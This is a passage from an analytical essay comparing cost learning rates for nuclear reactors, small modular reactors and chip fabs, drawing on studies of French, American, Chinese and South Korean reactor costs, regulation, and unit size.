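There is a simple reason why repeated units should make budgets more reliable. Suppose a developer's estimate for each turbine has a typical error of 30%. If the errors are unrelated, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the typical error for a farm of *n* turbines is 30% divided by the square root of *n*. For 100 turbines it is 3%. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, perhaps because steel prices affect every turbine, the typical error is:

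30% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.25, the cost error for 100 turbines is about 15%, and adding more turbines hardly reduces it. Repetition protects a developer from mistakes in individual units, but not from a flaw or price rise common to all of them. It also reveals shared problems early, because the cost of the first ten turbines is a good guide to the cost of the other ninety.

Modular projects also tend to be quicker, which could explain some of their advantage. In the article that Saïd Business School summarizes, Flyvbjerg notes that if a major pandemic occurs once a century, a project that takes 10 to 15 years has a 10% to 15% chance of encountering one, compared with 3% for a three-year project. Overruns also depend on the original cost estimate, which promoters who need political approval may have reason to set too low. The 2026 comparison doesn't separate the effect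 of modularity from the effects of speed or understated budgets.

Cost overruns are not evidence about learning rates. Gilbert and colleagues note that researchers use "cost escalation" both for rising costs from one reactor to the next and for rising costs within a single project. Either can happen without the other. Suppose the first plant has a budget of $1 billion and costs $1.5 billion, and after production doubles, the next has a budget of $800 million and costs $1.2 billion. Both overran by 50%, but the learning rate is 20%. If planners correctly predict that each plant will cost more than the last, there are no overruns, but the learning rate is negative.

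Learning can, however, affect overruns. According to Grist, solar projects with longer delays tended to cost less relative to their budgets, most likely because panel prices were falling steeply during construction. Cheaper panels may therefore explain part of solar power's excellent record on budgets, and a forecaster who counted low overruns and fast learning as separate advantages would count some of the same savings twice.

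## Nuclear construction costs: unit size or regulation?

Nuclear plants often go over budget, and in several countries later plants have also cost more than earlier ones, a pattern called negative learning. There are two main explanations. One is that reactors are large, complex and built on site, so builders get little practice and each project is hard to manage. The other is that governments kept tightening safety rules, so later plants needed more equipment and more checks.

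If large units are the cause, costs should rise or stall in every country that builds large reactors. If regulation is the cause, costs should rise where and when rules tightened, and builders under stable rules should be able to cut the cost of large reactors. American data alone can't separate the two causes, because reactors grew and rules tightened in the same years. France and China are more useful because French reactors grew under fairly stable rules, while Chinese builders mostly repeated reactors of about one gigawatt.

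Most of the research uses overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

### France

France built 58 reactors of one basic type between 1971 and 2000. A single national utility, EDF, ordered them in large batches of standard designs, and regulators rarely surprised it. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), Grubler called this the most successful expansion of nuclear power in any industrialized country, but estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation.

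Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he spread EDF's yearly construction spending over the reactors it was building at the time. This works poorly for the beginning and end of the programme, when EDF was building few reactors. The factor of 3.5 compares those two periods.

In 2012 France's national audit office published costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to recalculate the increase and found that the last pair cost only 1.5 times as much as the first. Averaging the audited costs for each series, in 2010 euros, and adding Grubler's construction times gives:

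| Series | Size of each reactor | Number built | Average construction time | Average overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 6 | 63 months | €870 |
| CP1 | 900 MW | 18 | 65 months | €1,070 |
| CP2 | 900 MW | 10 | 67 months | €1,120 |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 months | €1,280 |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 months | €1,220 |
| N4 | 1,450 MW | 4 | 126 months | €1,440 |

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected the lower figure in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objecting that the auditors had counted €73 billion but left out another €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. But the omission can explain the gap between the two estimates only if nearly all of the missing money went on the last four reactors. If EDF spent it evenly across the programme, every reactor cost about 14% more and the increase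 is unchanged.

Both estimates imply negative learning. The number of French reactors doubled about 3.3 times between the end of the first series and the end of the last. The 65% cost increase between the first and last series in the table gives a learning rate of about −17%, and Grubler's factor of 3.5 gives about −47%.

Grubler suggested that the cause might be the technology itself, which comes in large, indivisible units and is hard to manage. EDF had expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, but more complicated sites and longer construction times cancelled the savings. He also blamed the decision to replace a proven American design with a French one, which ended in the troubled N4 series. He thought safety improvements had probably added little to costs, since they were never the main reason for changing the design.

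The audited costs support only part of this account. Of the €570 increase between the first and last series, €250 came while every reactor was still 900 megawatts, so larger units can't explain the whole increase. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that reactors with better safety records had cost more to build, which suggests that safety mattered more than Grubler thought.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found some learning among reactors of the same type. In their statistical model, each completed reactor is associated with a 1.2% higher cost for the next one. That increase is 0.5 percentage points smaller if the earlier reactor was in the same size class, and another 0.6 points smaller if it was of the same type. These effects almost cancel, so the model implies that repeating a design kept its cost steady. The estimates are uncertain because reactor size, construction time and EDF's total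 experience all rose together, and an ordinary regression on the 29 pairs showed no significant effects.

A simpler comparison gives the same impression. On ten occasions, EDF followed one pair of reactors with another pair of the same type at the same site. The later pair was cheaper in five cases and more expensive in the other five.

### The United States

American costs rose much faster. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied the overnight costs of 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that cost more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Official guidelines and published forecasts assumed that each doubling would cut costs by 1% to 10%.

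Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. In three of them the first plant was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest. This counts against a common defence of those forecasts, which is that the American average mixes many designs that might each have become cheaper with repetition.

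This is strong evidence that repeating a reactor design doesn't guarantee savings, but it doesn't show that experience made builders worse. The −115% also includes the effects of other changes over those years, including regulation, and plants of the same standard design differed outside the reactor.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 categories of cost for one standard Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the increase in total cost. The rest was the direct cost of materials, equipment and the labour to install them.

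Advocates of deregulation often cite the 72% because safety rules create work for engineers and inspectors, but bad planning does too. In 1988 the people who compiled the government database behind these figures blamed new rules, but also inflexible quality checks, managers distracted by inspections, late engineering drawings and low morale. These causes are hard to separate, since a new rule can delay a drawing, which can leave a crew idle.

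A survey of construction workers found them unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours. The lost time included 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours because of crowding or other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

### What the containment study measured

Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor. Its simple shape let them calculate costs from design drawings. For each material, they worked out direct cost per watt as:

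(volume ÷ plant output) × (share of material × price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

They then estimated how much each term had added to the cost. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but workers installed steel about 40% and concrete about 50% more slowly. Between 1987 and 2017 the main cause was a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, whose steel shell was five times as thick.

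Next, they assigned each change to one or more broader causes:

- **Safety interference:** inspectors and other safety staff slowing work on site.
- **Worsening despite doing:** falling performance that no rule directly required, such as crews waiting for tools.
- **Research and development:** changes to designs and procedures that took long work away from the site.
- **Other:** changes from outside the industry, such as the price of concrete.

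Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that safety interference accounted for about 30% of the increase in the building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017. The estimate relies on judgement, since nobody measured how many working hours were lost to inspectors. For example, they used their knowledge of construction to divide the slower installation of the 1970s and 1980s among the first three causes, and checked their choices against patents and journal articles.

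The 30% could be too low an estimate of regulation's effect. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the thicker steel shell as research and development, although the new design was partly meant to cool the reactor safely without an operator. They did the same with new quality-control procedures, even when regulators had demanded them. The 30% could also be too high, if poor management would have slowed the work anyway.

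It doesn't apply to a whole plant. The containment building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987. IFP nevertheless cites the study as finding that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. That claim differs from the study's finding and covers a different period.

The AP1000 also shows the limits of modular construction. Its builders used prefabricated steel modules for parts of the containment and a neighbouring building, hoping to save labour on site. But workers still had to weld the modules together, run pipes and cables through them and pass extra quality checks. At the two American AP1000 projects, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the rates in industry guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

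### The dispute over the worldwide record

Most early research covered only France and the United States. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus extended it to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. (Ted Nordhaus is from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power.) They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Costs had risen steeply in the United States and more mildly in several other countries, but had fallen by about half in South Korea.

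If the South Korean figures are right, large reactors don't always get more expensive. But Koomey and colleagues pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the study gave the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places, and they suspected that some of the costs were estimates for unfinished plants.

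Critics also objected to including the earliest reactors. American costs fell during the 1950s and 1960s, but many of those plants were demonstration reactors of a few tens of megawatts. Koomey and colleagues doubted that such plants were much of a guide to building 1,000-megawatt reactors. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, gives those early years more weight, arguing that nuclear costs were falling rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, when something disrupted the industry and costs began to rise. Reactors were getting larger both before and after this change, so growth in size alone doesn't explain the reversal.

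The sharpest disagreement was over whether to count interest. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus left it out to isolate the cost of the reactor itself. Their critics replied that it belongs in the total because long construction is part of building a large, complex plant on site. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest rose from about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s to about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Total cost therefore rose almost twice as much as overnight cost did.

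Overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders learned to use less labour and material, but total cost is more useful for deciding whether to order a plant. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, accused both sets of critics of confusing different questions, such as whether costs rise over time and whether a plant exceeds its budget.

### Rules that changed during construction

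In 2024 Ted Nordhaus restated the case against regulation in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, arguing that American costs had jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. The first jump followed Calvert Cliffs, a 1971 court decision that required full environmental reviews of nuclear plants. Plants finished under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second jump followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plants under construction at the time had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants completed earlier.

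The timing of the cost jumps fits the regulatory explanation well, but the jumps may not explain the whole increase. Together they multiply costs by 3.5, whereas IFP reports that plants begun in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much as those begun in the late 1960s. These figures compare different groups of plants, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of other causes. Nordhaus accepts that a lack of standard designs, rising wages and materials prices, and utilities with little reason to save money all contributed.

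*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) makes a narrower argument that the evidence supports better. It calls rule changes during construction the best-documented cause of rising American costs. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many applied to half-built plants, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work.

The effects of Three Mile Island suggest why timing matters. IFP cites an estimate that the safety changes after the accident raised a new plant's labour costs by 10% and its materials costs by 15%. If that is roughly right, the new equipment and procedures alone can't explain why plants already under construction cost 2.8 times as much. Rework, idle crews and delay could explain much of the rest, though many of these plants were probably already in trouble. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American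 nuclear cancellations came before the accident.

Plants built under the same rules also varied widely in cost. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares engineering estimates for two versions of an American reactor entering service in 1987. The version based on the better-run projects had an estimated overnight cost of $1.46 billion and a construction time of 72 months, compared with $2.53 billion and 98 months for the version based on typical projects.

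In their model, Forsyth and colleagues attributed 41% of the gap, including interest, to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers. They calculated the regulator's share by assuming that the regulator caused all the rework due to incomplete designs. Both versions were subject to the rules of 1987, so the comparison leaves out any costs that those rules imposed on every plant. But it does show that good management could make a large difference even under strict regulation.

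Pielke concludes that rising costs were a policy choice. This is a reasonable conclusion for much of the American record, but French costs rose without comparably large changes in regulation. Pielke attributes the French increases mainly to the switch to more complex designs and counts that switch as a choice too. EDF could have kept building the 900-megawatt reactor, but the audited record suggests that the reactor's cost would at best have stayed the same.

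### China and South Korea

China is the best test of what happens when a country keeps building large reactors with steady political support. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they halved by the early 2000s and then stayed about the same. Most Chinese reactors are about one gigawatt, as large as many American and French reactors.

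Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in costs mainly to Chinese companies replacing foreign suppliers. Some Chinese-made components, including tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imports. Stable regulation, cheap state loans and a long series of orders also helped. Plants with a larger share of domestic content were cheaper, but that share rose over time, so other changes in those years could explain part of the difference.

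Replacing imports with cheaper domestic parts differs from learning by repetition because a country can make each replacement only once. The savings stop after it has replaced nearly all the imports, which would explain why Chinese costs halved and then levelled off.

In the Harvard talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu reported looking more directly for learning from repeated construction and finding little. One of China's two most common reactor designs showed no significant fall in cost with repetition. The other became cheaper, but its builders were also buying more from Chinese suppliers and putting more reactors on each site. When plants had two reactors, the second took about as long to build as the first.

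Liu also studied how long each stage of construction took. Among plants of roughly the same size, firms got faster at building the concrete structures, which are similar from plant to plant, but slower at installing equipment, which varied between designs and became more complicated. This is what Malhotra and Schmidt's grid of complexity and customization would predict.

The Chinese cost data have serious limits. Liu collected them from news stories, industry reports, yearbooks, environmental assessments and interviews, because no independently audited figures exist. Most sources gave only total investment, which Liu converted to overnight cost by assuming an interest rate of 3.5%. Liu also assumed that twin reactors cost the same, so the data can't be used to test whether the second was cheaper to build. Liu tried to use final costs, which can be far above budget. The Taishan plant, for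 example, cost about 70% more than planned.

Accounts of the same data also differ. Pielke cites Liu and colleagues for a 75% fall, from about $5,180 per kilowatt at China's Daya Bay plant to about $1,300 for the latest domestic design, the Hualong One. In the talk, Liu put the Hualong One at about $2,000 and described current costs as $1,800 to $2,500. The broad pattern of a fall followed by stability is more reliable than any single figure.

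China's rules were not completely stable either. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Chinese government moved to designs with more safety features, and the first plants of each kind cost more and took longer to build. Location also affects cost. According to Liu, a Hualong One reactor costs about twice as much in Pakistan as in China, though the design and size are the same.

South Korea's record, if accurate, comes closer to real learning. Pielke puts the cost of its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, at about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Costs fell to $1,690 for reactors begun in 1997, then rose to between $1,760 and $2,060 for the latest ones. Over 28 reactors, the learning rate is roughly 11% to 13% per doubling of the number built, slightly above the 9% predicted by Sweerts and colleagues' line for one-gigawatt units. However, this estimate compares an imported first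 reactor with domestic ones and hasn't been adjusted for growth in reactor size.

### How size and regulation could act together

Unit size alone does not determine whether a technology gets cheaper. Large reactors became cheaper for a time in China and apparently in South Korea, and costs for similar reactors rose much faster in the United States than in France. Coal plants also had large units, yet Healey found a learning rate of 14% for them after removing the effect of economies of scale.

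Regulation alone doesn't explain nuclear construction costs either. Even under favourable conditions, French costs rose and Chinese costs stopped falling. No country's nuclear costs have fallen the way solar power's have. At solar's rate of 11% a year, costs fall by 90% in 20 years, while South Korea's nuclear costs fell by about half in 25 years and then rose again.

The two causes probably make each other worse. A new safety rule for solar panels affects the panels a factory hasn't made yet. A new rule for reactors can affect every plant under construction, and the longer a plant takes to build, the more rules change before it is finished. Suppose a plant would take T₀ years under fixed rules, and each year of construction brings enough new rules to add *k* years of work. The total construction time is then:

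T = T₀ / (1 − k)

If T₀ is five years and each year's new rules add three months, the plant takes 6.7 years. If they add six months, it takes ten years. Doubling the pace of rule changes therefore triples the delay, because the delay exposes the plant to more changes. This compounding hardly affects a product that takes a day to make.

Working on site adds to the problem because builders can't easily set a half-finished reactor aside while engineers redraw a pipe. Thousands of workers may have to wait or move to another task. If a crew has already poured the concrete, a small design change can require demolition.

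Regulation is also partly a result of the technology. A large reactor produces dangerous heat even after it shuts down, so it needs cooling systems that still work when the plant is damaged. Engineers discovered some of the risks only after construction had begun. IFP notes that American reactor designs did not account for earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. Governments could hardly have ignored such risks, though they can choose how strictly to regulate them and whether to apply new rules to plants already under construction.

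In this model, stable rules would remove the extra years of delay but not the original five, so engineers would still be slow to test improvements.

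## Small reactors as a test within one technology

If large reactors improve slowly because each one takes years to build, smaller ones should improve faster. Researchers can test this with small modular reactors, which produce up to 300 megawatts each and consist largely of factory-made parts. Comparing them with large reactors isolates the effect of size better than comparing reactors with solar panels, which also differ in their physics, regulators and buyers. Small and large reactors both split uranium to make steam, and the same agency licenses both. The BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor under construction at Darlington in Ontario, borrows from the design of a larger reactor that American regulators had already certified.

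Small reactors also differ from large ones in ways other than size. American licensing fees are about the same for any reactor, so they are higher per kilowatt for small ones. *Right-Sizing Reactors* (Lovering 2025), released by the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance in January 2026, gives average fees totaling $98 million for a new design, site and plant. That is $49 per kilowatt for a pair of 1,000-megawatt reactors and almost $20,000 per kilowatt for a single 5-megawatt one, although later reactors of the same design wouldn't need a new design certification. Safety rules can differ too. In 2022 the American regulator accepted a method that could let NuScale, a small-reactor company, end its emergency planning zone at the site boundary instead of ten miles away.

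### How many units it takes to break even

A smaller reactor loses economies of unit scale. Lovering estimates the loss with a scale exponent *s* of 0.6, the average from a review of 28 older studies. At that value, a 250-megawatt reactor costs 74% more per kilowatt than a 1,000-megawatt one. The studies' exponents ranged from 0.25 to 1, even though they all used American reactors completed before the Three Mile Island accident. The extra cost per kilowatt could therefore be anywhere from zero to 183%.

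Builders have to recover this loss by making later units cheaper. If the cost of the large reactor stays fixed, the small one matches it per kilowatt at unit number:

n = (size ratio)^((1 − s)/b)

Here *b* is the exponent in Wright's law. With a size ratio of 4, an *s* of 0.6 and a learning rate of 20%, *n* is 5.6, so the sixth small reactor is the first to be cheaper. Other assumptions give very different answers:

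| Learning rate of small reactors | s = 0.6 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.6, and large reactors learn at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6th unit | 4th | 3rd | 7th |
| 15% | 11th | 6th | 4th | 17th |
| 10% | 39th | 16th | 7th | 329th |
| 5% | 1,797th | 276th | 43rd | Never |

The last column compares the two sizes after builders have installed the same total capacity of each. Buyers also pay for the expensive early units. In the most favourable case for *s* = 0.6, the sixth small reactor is cheaper than the large one, but the average cost of the series doesn't fall below the large reactor's cost until the fifteenth unit.

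Lovering cites modelling in which small reactors overtake large ones within the first dozen units. With an *s* of 0.6, this requires that small reactors have a learning rate of at least 14% and that large reactors never get cheaper. In engineering models by Lyons, in *The Effect of Supply Chain Configuration on Small Modular Reactor Economics*, and by Nøland, Hjelmeland and Korpås, small reactors can also catch up if standard designs and learning bring costs down far enough.

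Past nuclear learning rates make 14% look optimistic. *Capital cost evaluation of advanced reactor designs under uncertainty and risk* (Stewart, 2022), an MIT doctoral thesis, uses an average rate of 6.4%. The published low estimates it draws on have an average of 2.5%, and the high estimates have an average of 12.5%. At 6.4%, the small reactor would break even only after more than 330 units had been built. Some older estimates are higher. One group of researchers found that costs fell by 10% each time an American engineering firm doubled the number of reactors it had built, and another group found that they fell by 28%.

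Sweerts and colleagues fitted a line relating unit size to learning rate across 41 energy technologies. On that line, cutting a reactor to a quarter of its size raises its expected learning rate by less than one percentage point. Factory production has to raise the rate by far more than that if small reactors are to recover a 74% penalty.

Building more units for the same capacity isn't enough to make small reactors cheaper either. Lovering notes that a utility ordering 7 gigawatts could buy 7 reactors of 1 gigawatt or 23 of 300 megawatts. If *s* is 0.6 and both sizes have a learning rate of 20%, the 23rd small reactor still costs 10% more per kilowatt than the seventh large one. If the learning rate is 10%, it costs 35% more.

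The penalty is harder to estimate for microreactors, which Lovering defines as those under 50 megawatts. One researcher scaled down from a large plant costing $6,100 per kilowatt and estimated that a 10-megawatt unit would cost $48,100 per kilowatt. Lovering objects that the scaling formula works only for different sizes of the same design, whereas some microreactors replace pumps with much simpler heat pipes. Estimates based on individual components suggest that the first units would cost three to four times as much per kilowatt as a large reactor. At a learning rate of 20%, makers would close that gap after 31 to 75 units, but at 10% they would need between about 1,400 and 9,100.

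Makers could sell microreactors long before then to customers who can't buy power from a large plant. Remote sites often depend on diesel generators, whose electricity costs 15 to 60 cents per kilowatt-hour. But these markets may be too small to support a long production run. Canada's off-grid mines need about 685 megawatts in total, enough for roughly 70 reactors of 10 megawatts each.

### A narrower spread of costs

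Stewart simulated the construction of eight reactor designs, adding random delays from design changes, mistakes and late parts. One comparison covered three ways to build about 2,600 megawatts: two large boiling-water reactors, nine small ones similar to the BWRX-300, or three plants with twelve 77-megawatt reactors each. Stewart tested each option at three interest rates, with construction workers either plentiful or scarce.

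The two large reactors had a lower median cost than the nine small ones in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where interest was 12% and workers were scarce, the small reactors had a slightly lower median cost. The small reactors' costs were also more predictable. Across the designs in the thesis, the high end of the cost range was 10% to 11% above the median for small reactors and 16% to 24% above it for large ones.

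The simulation supports the idea that mistakes cost less when the first unit is small, but some of the narrower spread comes from Stewart's assumptions. The model makes the chance of human error proportional to the hours of work on site, so each task has an 18% chance of error on the first small reactor and 44% on the large one. Stewart acknowledges that a review of very large projects found no statistically significant link of this kind. The model also limits design changes to the first unit, so eight of the nine small reactors have none, compared with one of the two large ones.

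The plants with the smallest reactors had the highest median cost, 40% to 50% above that of the two large reactors, partly because each group of twelve small reactors sat in a huge cooling pool that crews had to build on site. The amount of site work seems to affect construction risk more than the size of the reactor does.

Small reactors also saved more per kilowatt from modular construction. For one small design with a free-standing steel containment, factory-made modules cut construction from 94 months to 35 and saved about $2,400 per kilowatt at 8% interest. For a similar reactor seven times larger, they cut construction from 80 months to 34 but saved only about $900 per kilowatt. Stewart concludes that small reactors must use modules to avoid very high overheads. Modules saved almost as much time on the larger reactor, so faster construction isn't unique to small reactors.

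A shortage of workers lengthened construction by 41% for the first large plants and only 3% for the first small ones. Small reactors need fewer people at each site but more per megawatt. Stewart, Wilkinson and Krellenstein (2026) estimate that building 200 gigawatts of 300-megawatt reactors would take a permanent construction workforce of about 117,000, nearly twice as many people as building the same capacity of AP1000s.

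### The AP1000's factory-made modules

The AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor of about 1,100 megawatts, shows how far modular construction can fall short of a model in practice. At the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina, which its owners later abandoned, 46 of the 146 structural modules arrived between 6 and 18 months late. One module, the steel enclosure for the steam generators, was made of 47 smaller pieces, and crews couldn't add the next ring of the containment vessel until it was in place. One late piece could therefore stop work on much of the building. These parts were not very modular by Baldwin and Clark's definition, because the schedule for each depended heavily on the others.

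The design was also unfinished when construction began. Westinghouse requested 188 licence amendments and exemptions for the first of the two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia, and 122 of them concerned structures, equipment or electrical systems. Stewart thinks such changes very likely caused the low on-site productivity that Eash-Gates and colleagues also found.

The second Vogtle reactor cost less to build than the first, partly because of learning, according to Lovering (2026). But with only two reactors, it is hard to tell whether the cost fell because of learning or because the first unit's design problems had been resolved.

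### Darlington and other projects

Darlington is the first small modular reactor project in a G7 country, and it already has some of the AP1000's problems. In May 2025, Ontario approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for four reactors, including C$7.7 billion for the first. In November 2026 the owner, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), announced that the first reactor would exceed that cost and miss its October 2030 start date. World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports that OPG blamed unfinished engineering by the reactor's designer, GE Vernova Hitachi, and that OPG expects to complete most of its new estimate by mid-2027. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule*, infers that detailed engineering has fallen behind construction, as it did with the AP1000.

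The original budget also depended on fast learning. The first reactor's C$7.7 billion includes C$1.6 billion of works that all four will share, according to an analysis of the project's published costs by the energy news site Joule Post (2026). Without those works, the budget is C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, which implies a learning rate of just under 20%. At a rate of 10%, the four would cost about C$23.3 billion in total, including the shared works, even if the first stayed on budget. The implied rate may overstate the learning that planners expected, since the first reactor's budget may include other one-off costs, such as engineering.

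Even on the original budget, Darlington's electricity would cost about as much as electricity from a new large reactor. Joule Post calculates 13 to 19 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while the investment bank Lazard estimates 14 to 22 cents for large reactors. Joule Post says new solar or wind power costs roughly half as much.

NuScale's first American project was to be six 77-megawatt reactors in Idaho for a group of utilities based in Utah. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt, an increase the developers blamed mainly on inflation and higher interest rates. They cancelled the project that November, before construction began, because too few utilities had agreed to buy the power. Because the reactors were never built, the project will never appear in a learning curve, and omissions like this can make data on small technologies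 too favourable.

China's HTR-PM has two small gas-cooled reactors that share one turbine of about 200 megawatts. It began commercial operation in December 2023, eleven years after construction started. Chinese builders have finished many gigawatt reactors in much less time. But the HTR-PM was a new kind of reactor, so its slow construction is weak evidence of how long a tenth copy would take. There is no independently audited figure for its cost.

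Small modular reactors operate only in Russia and China, according to *Small Modular Reactors Finally Have Real Momentum in the U.S.* (Zaremba, 2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, received a permit in September 2026 to build one, a BWRX-300, but had not set a date to start construction.

Some companies have enlarged their designs before building any commercial units. NuScale's reactor grew from 50 megawatts to 77, and Oklo's Aurora reactor grew from 15 to 75. These companies evidently expect larger units to save them money, at least until they have enough orders to justify a factory.

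### Results that would count for or against small units

Nobody has yet built a small power reactor in a long factory series, so the central claim remains untested. Lovering, writing in August 2026, calls the case for small reactors "more hypothetical" than the case for large ones and argues that the case for small reactors depends on factory production and firm orders. Companies need orders to justify building a factory, but buyers want to see the lower prices that only a factory could bring.

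To test this fairly, researchers would need to track the cost of one small reactor design from its second unit to at least its sixteenth. If they started with the first unit and it had been unusually expensive because of early problems, the later drop in cost would look like fast learning. Between the second and sixteenth units, cost per kilowatt would fall by 39% at a learning rate of 15%, 27% at 10% and 14% at 5%. Researchers would also need to hold the reactor's size fixed and adjust for changes in wages, suppliers and regulation.

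A learning rate of 15% or more for small reactors would favour small units if large reactors under the same regulator were learning much more slowly. If small reactors learned no faster than South Korea's large ones apparently did, at 11% to 13%, that would count against unit size as the main cause of slow progress. Four reactors at Darlington can't settle the question, because the number built doubles only once between the second and the fourth.

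Researchers would also need a series of large reactors with factory-made modules. If those improved as fast with experience as the small ones, modularity or standardization, rather than size, would explain the improvement. The American government has committed $17.5 billion to finance parts for up to ten more AP1000s, but as of August 2026 no utility had announced an order.

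## Chips: fast improvement from very expensive factories

Unlike small reactors, computer chips have been mass-produced for decades, and few products have improved as fast. A theory based on unit size would predict this, because chips are small and their makers repeat each design millions of times. But the factories that make them are among the most expensive in the world.

A new fab, or chip factory, costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). The newest ones cost more. The consulting firm IBS put the cost of a fab at $28 billion for 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced now in production, and $20 billion for the previous generation, 3-nanometre chips, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Both estimates are for a fab that can process 50,000 wafers a month. (A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips at once.)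 Samsung's Texas fab, with a similar planned output, has more than $37 billion in funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*.

The machines inside are also large units. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A standard EUV machine costs about $180 million, and the newest type, called High-NA, costs about $380 million, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware). A High-NA machine weighs 150 tonnes, and 250 engineers need six months to assemble it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it shipped 48 in 2025.

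Fab costs have been rising for decades. Under Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) describes a second law, under which the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. If both laws hold for 20 years, a fab becomes 32 times as expensive, but each chip has 1,024 times as many transistors.

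### Whether to count the chip or the factory

One answer to the puzzle is that the product is the chip, which is small. A wafer has room for about 110 chips of 500 square millimetres, a large size for a chip, so a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month can make about 66 million such chips a year. If the owner writes off the fab's $28 billion cost over five years at full output, this adds about $9,300 to the cost of each wafer, or $85 per chip.

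Sweerts and colleagues reason the same way about other technologies, noting that makers of small products such as batteries and fuel cells can still benefit from large factories.

But by the same reasoning, nuclear power could also count as a granular technology, because a reactor is a factory for electricity and each kilowatt-hour it produces is small, cheap and identical to the others. If forecasters can treat the product as the unit when costs fall and the factory as the unit when costs rise, no evidence could refute the theory.

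Forecasters can avoid this by following a fixed procedure before they look at past costs:

1. Name the product whose cost they want to forecast, and use the smallest complete version that a customer can buy as the unit.
2. If a plant makes the product, treat the plant as a second technology with its own unit size.
3. Weight the two forecasts by their shares of the product's cost.

Building the reactor accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity, so the forecast for nuclear power depends mainly on the reactor's size. In the example above, the fab accounts for a little under a third of the $30,000 that IBS expects a customer to pay for a 2-nanometre wafer. Its share of an AI chip's price is smaller, because the buyer also pays for memory, assembly and the designer's profit. The chip's size therefore matters more than the fab's, though the fab's share would double if the fab ran half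 empty.

This procedure makes the theory testable, because the theory then predicts that fabs themselves will get cheaper slowly. That prediction was wrong for most of the industry's history. Moore's law and Rock's law together imply that a fab's cost per transistor halved every four years, assuming the number of chips made per fab stayed the same. That is a fall of 16% a year, faster than the 11% a year for solar panels.

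The latest figures fit the theory better. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre fab costs 40% more than a 3-nanometre one with the same capacity. The technology site Live in the Future reports that the 2-nanometre process fits only 15% to 23% more transistors into the same area. The fab cost per transistor has therefore risen by 14% to 22%.

### How a fab improves

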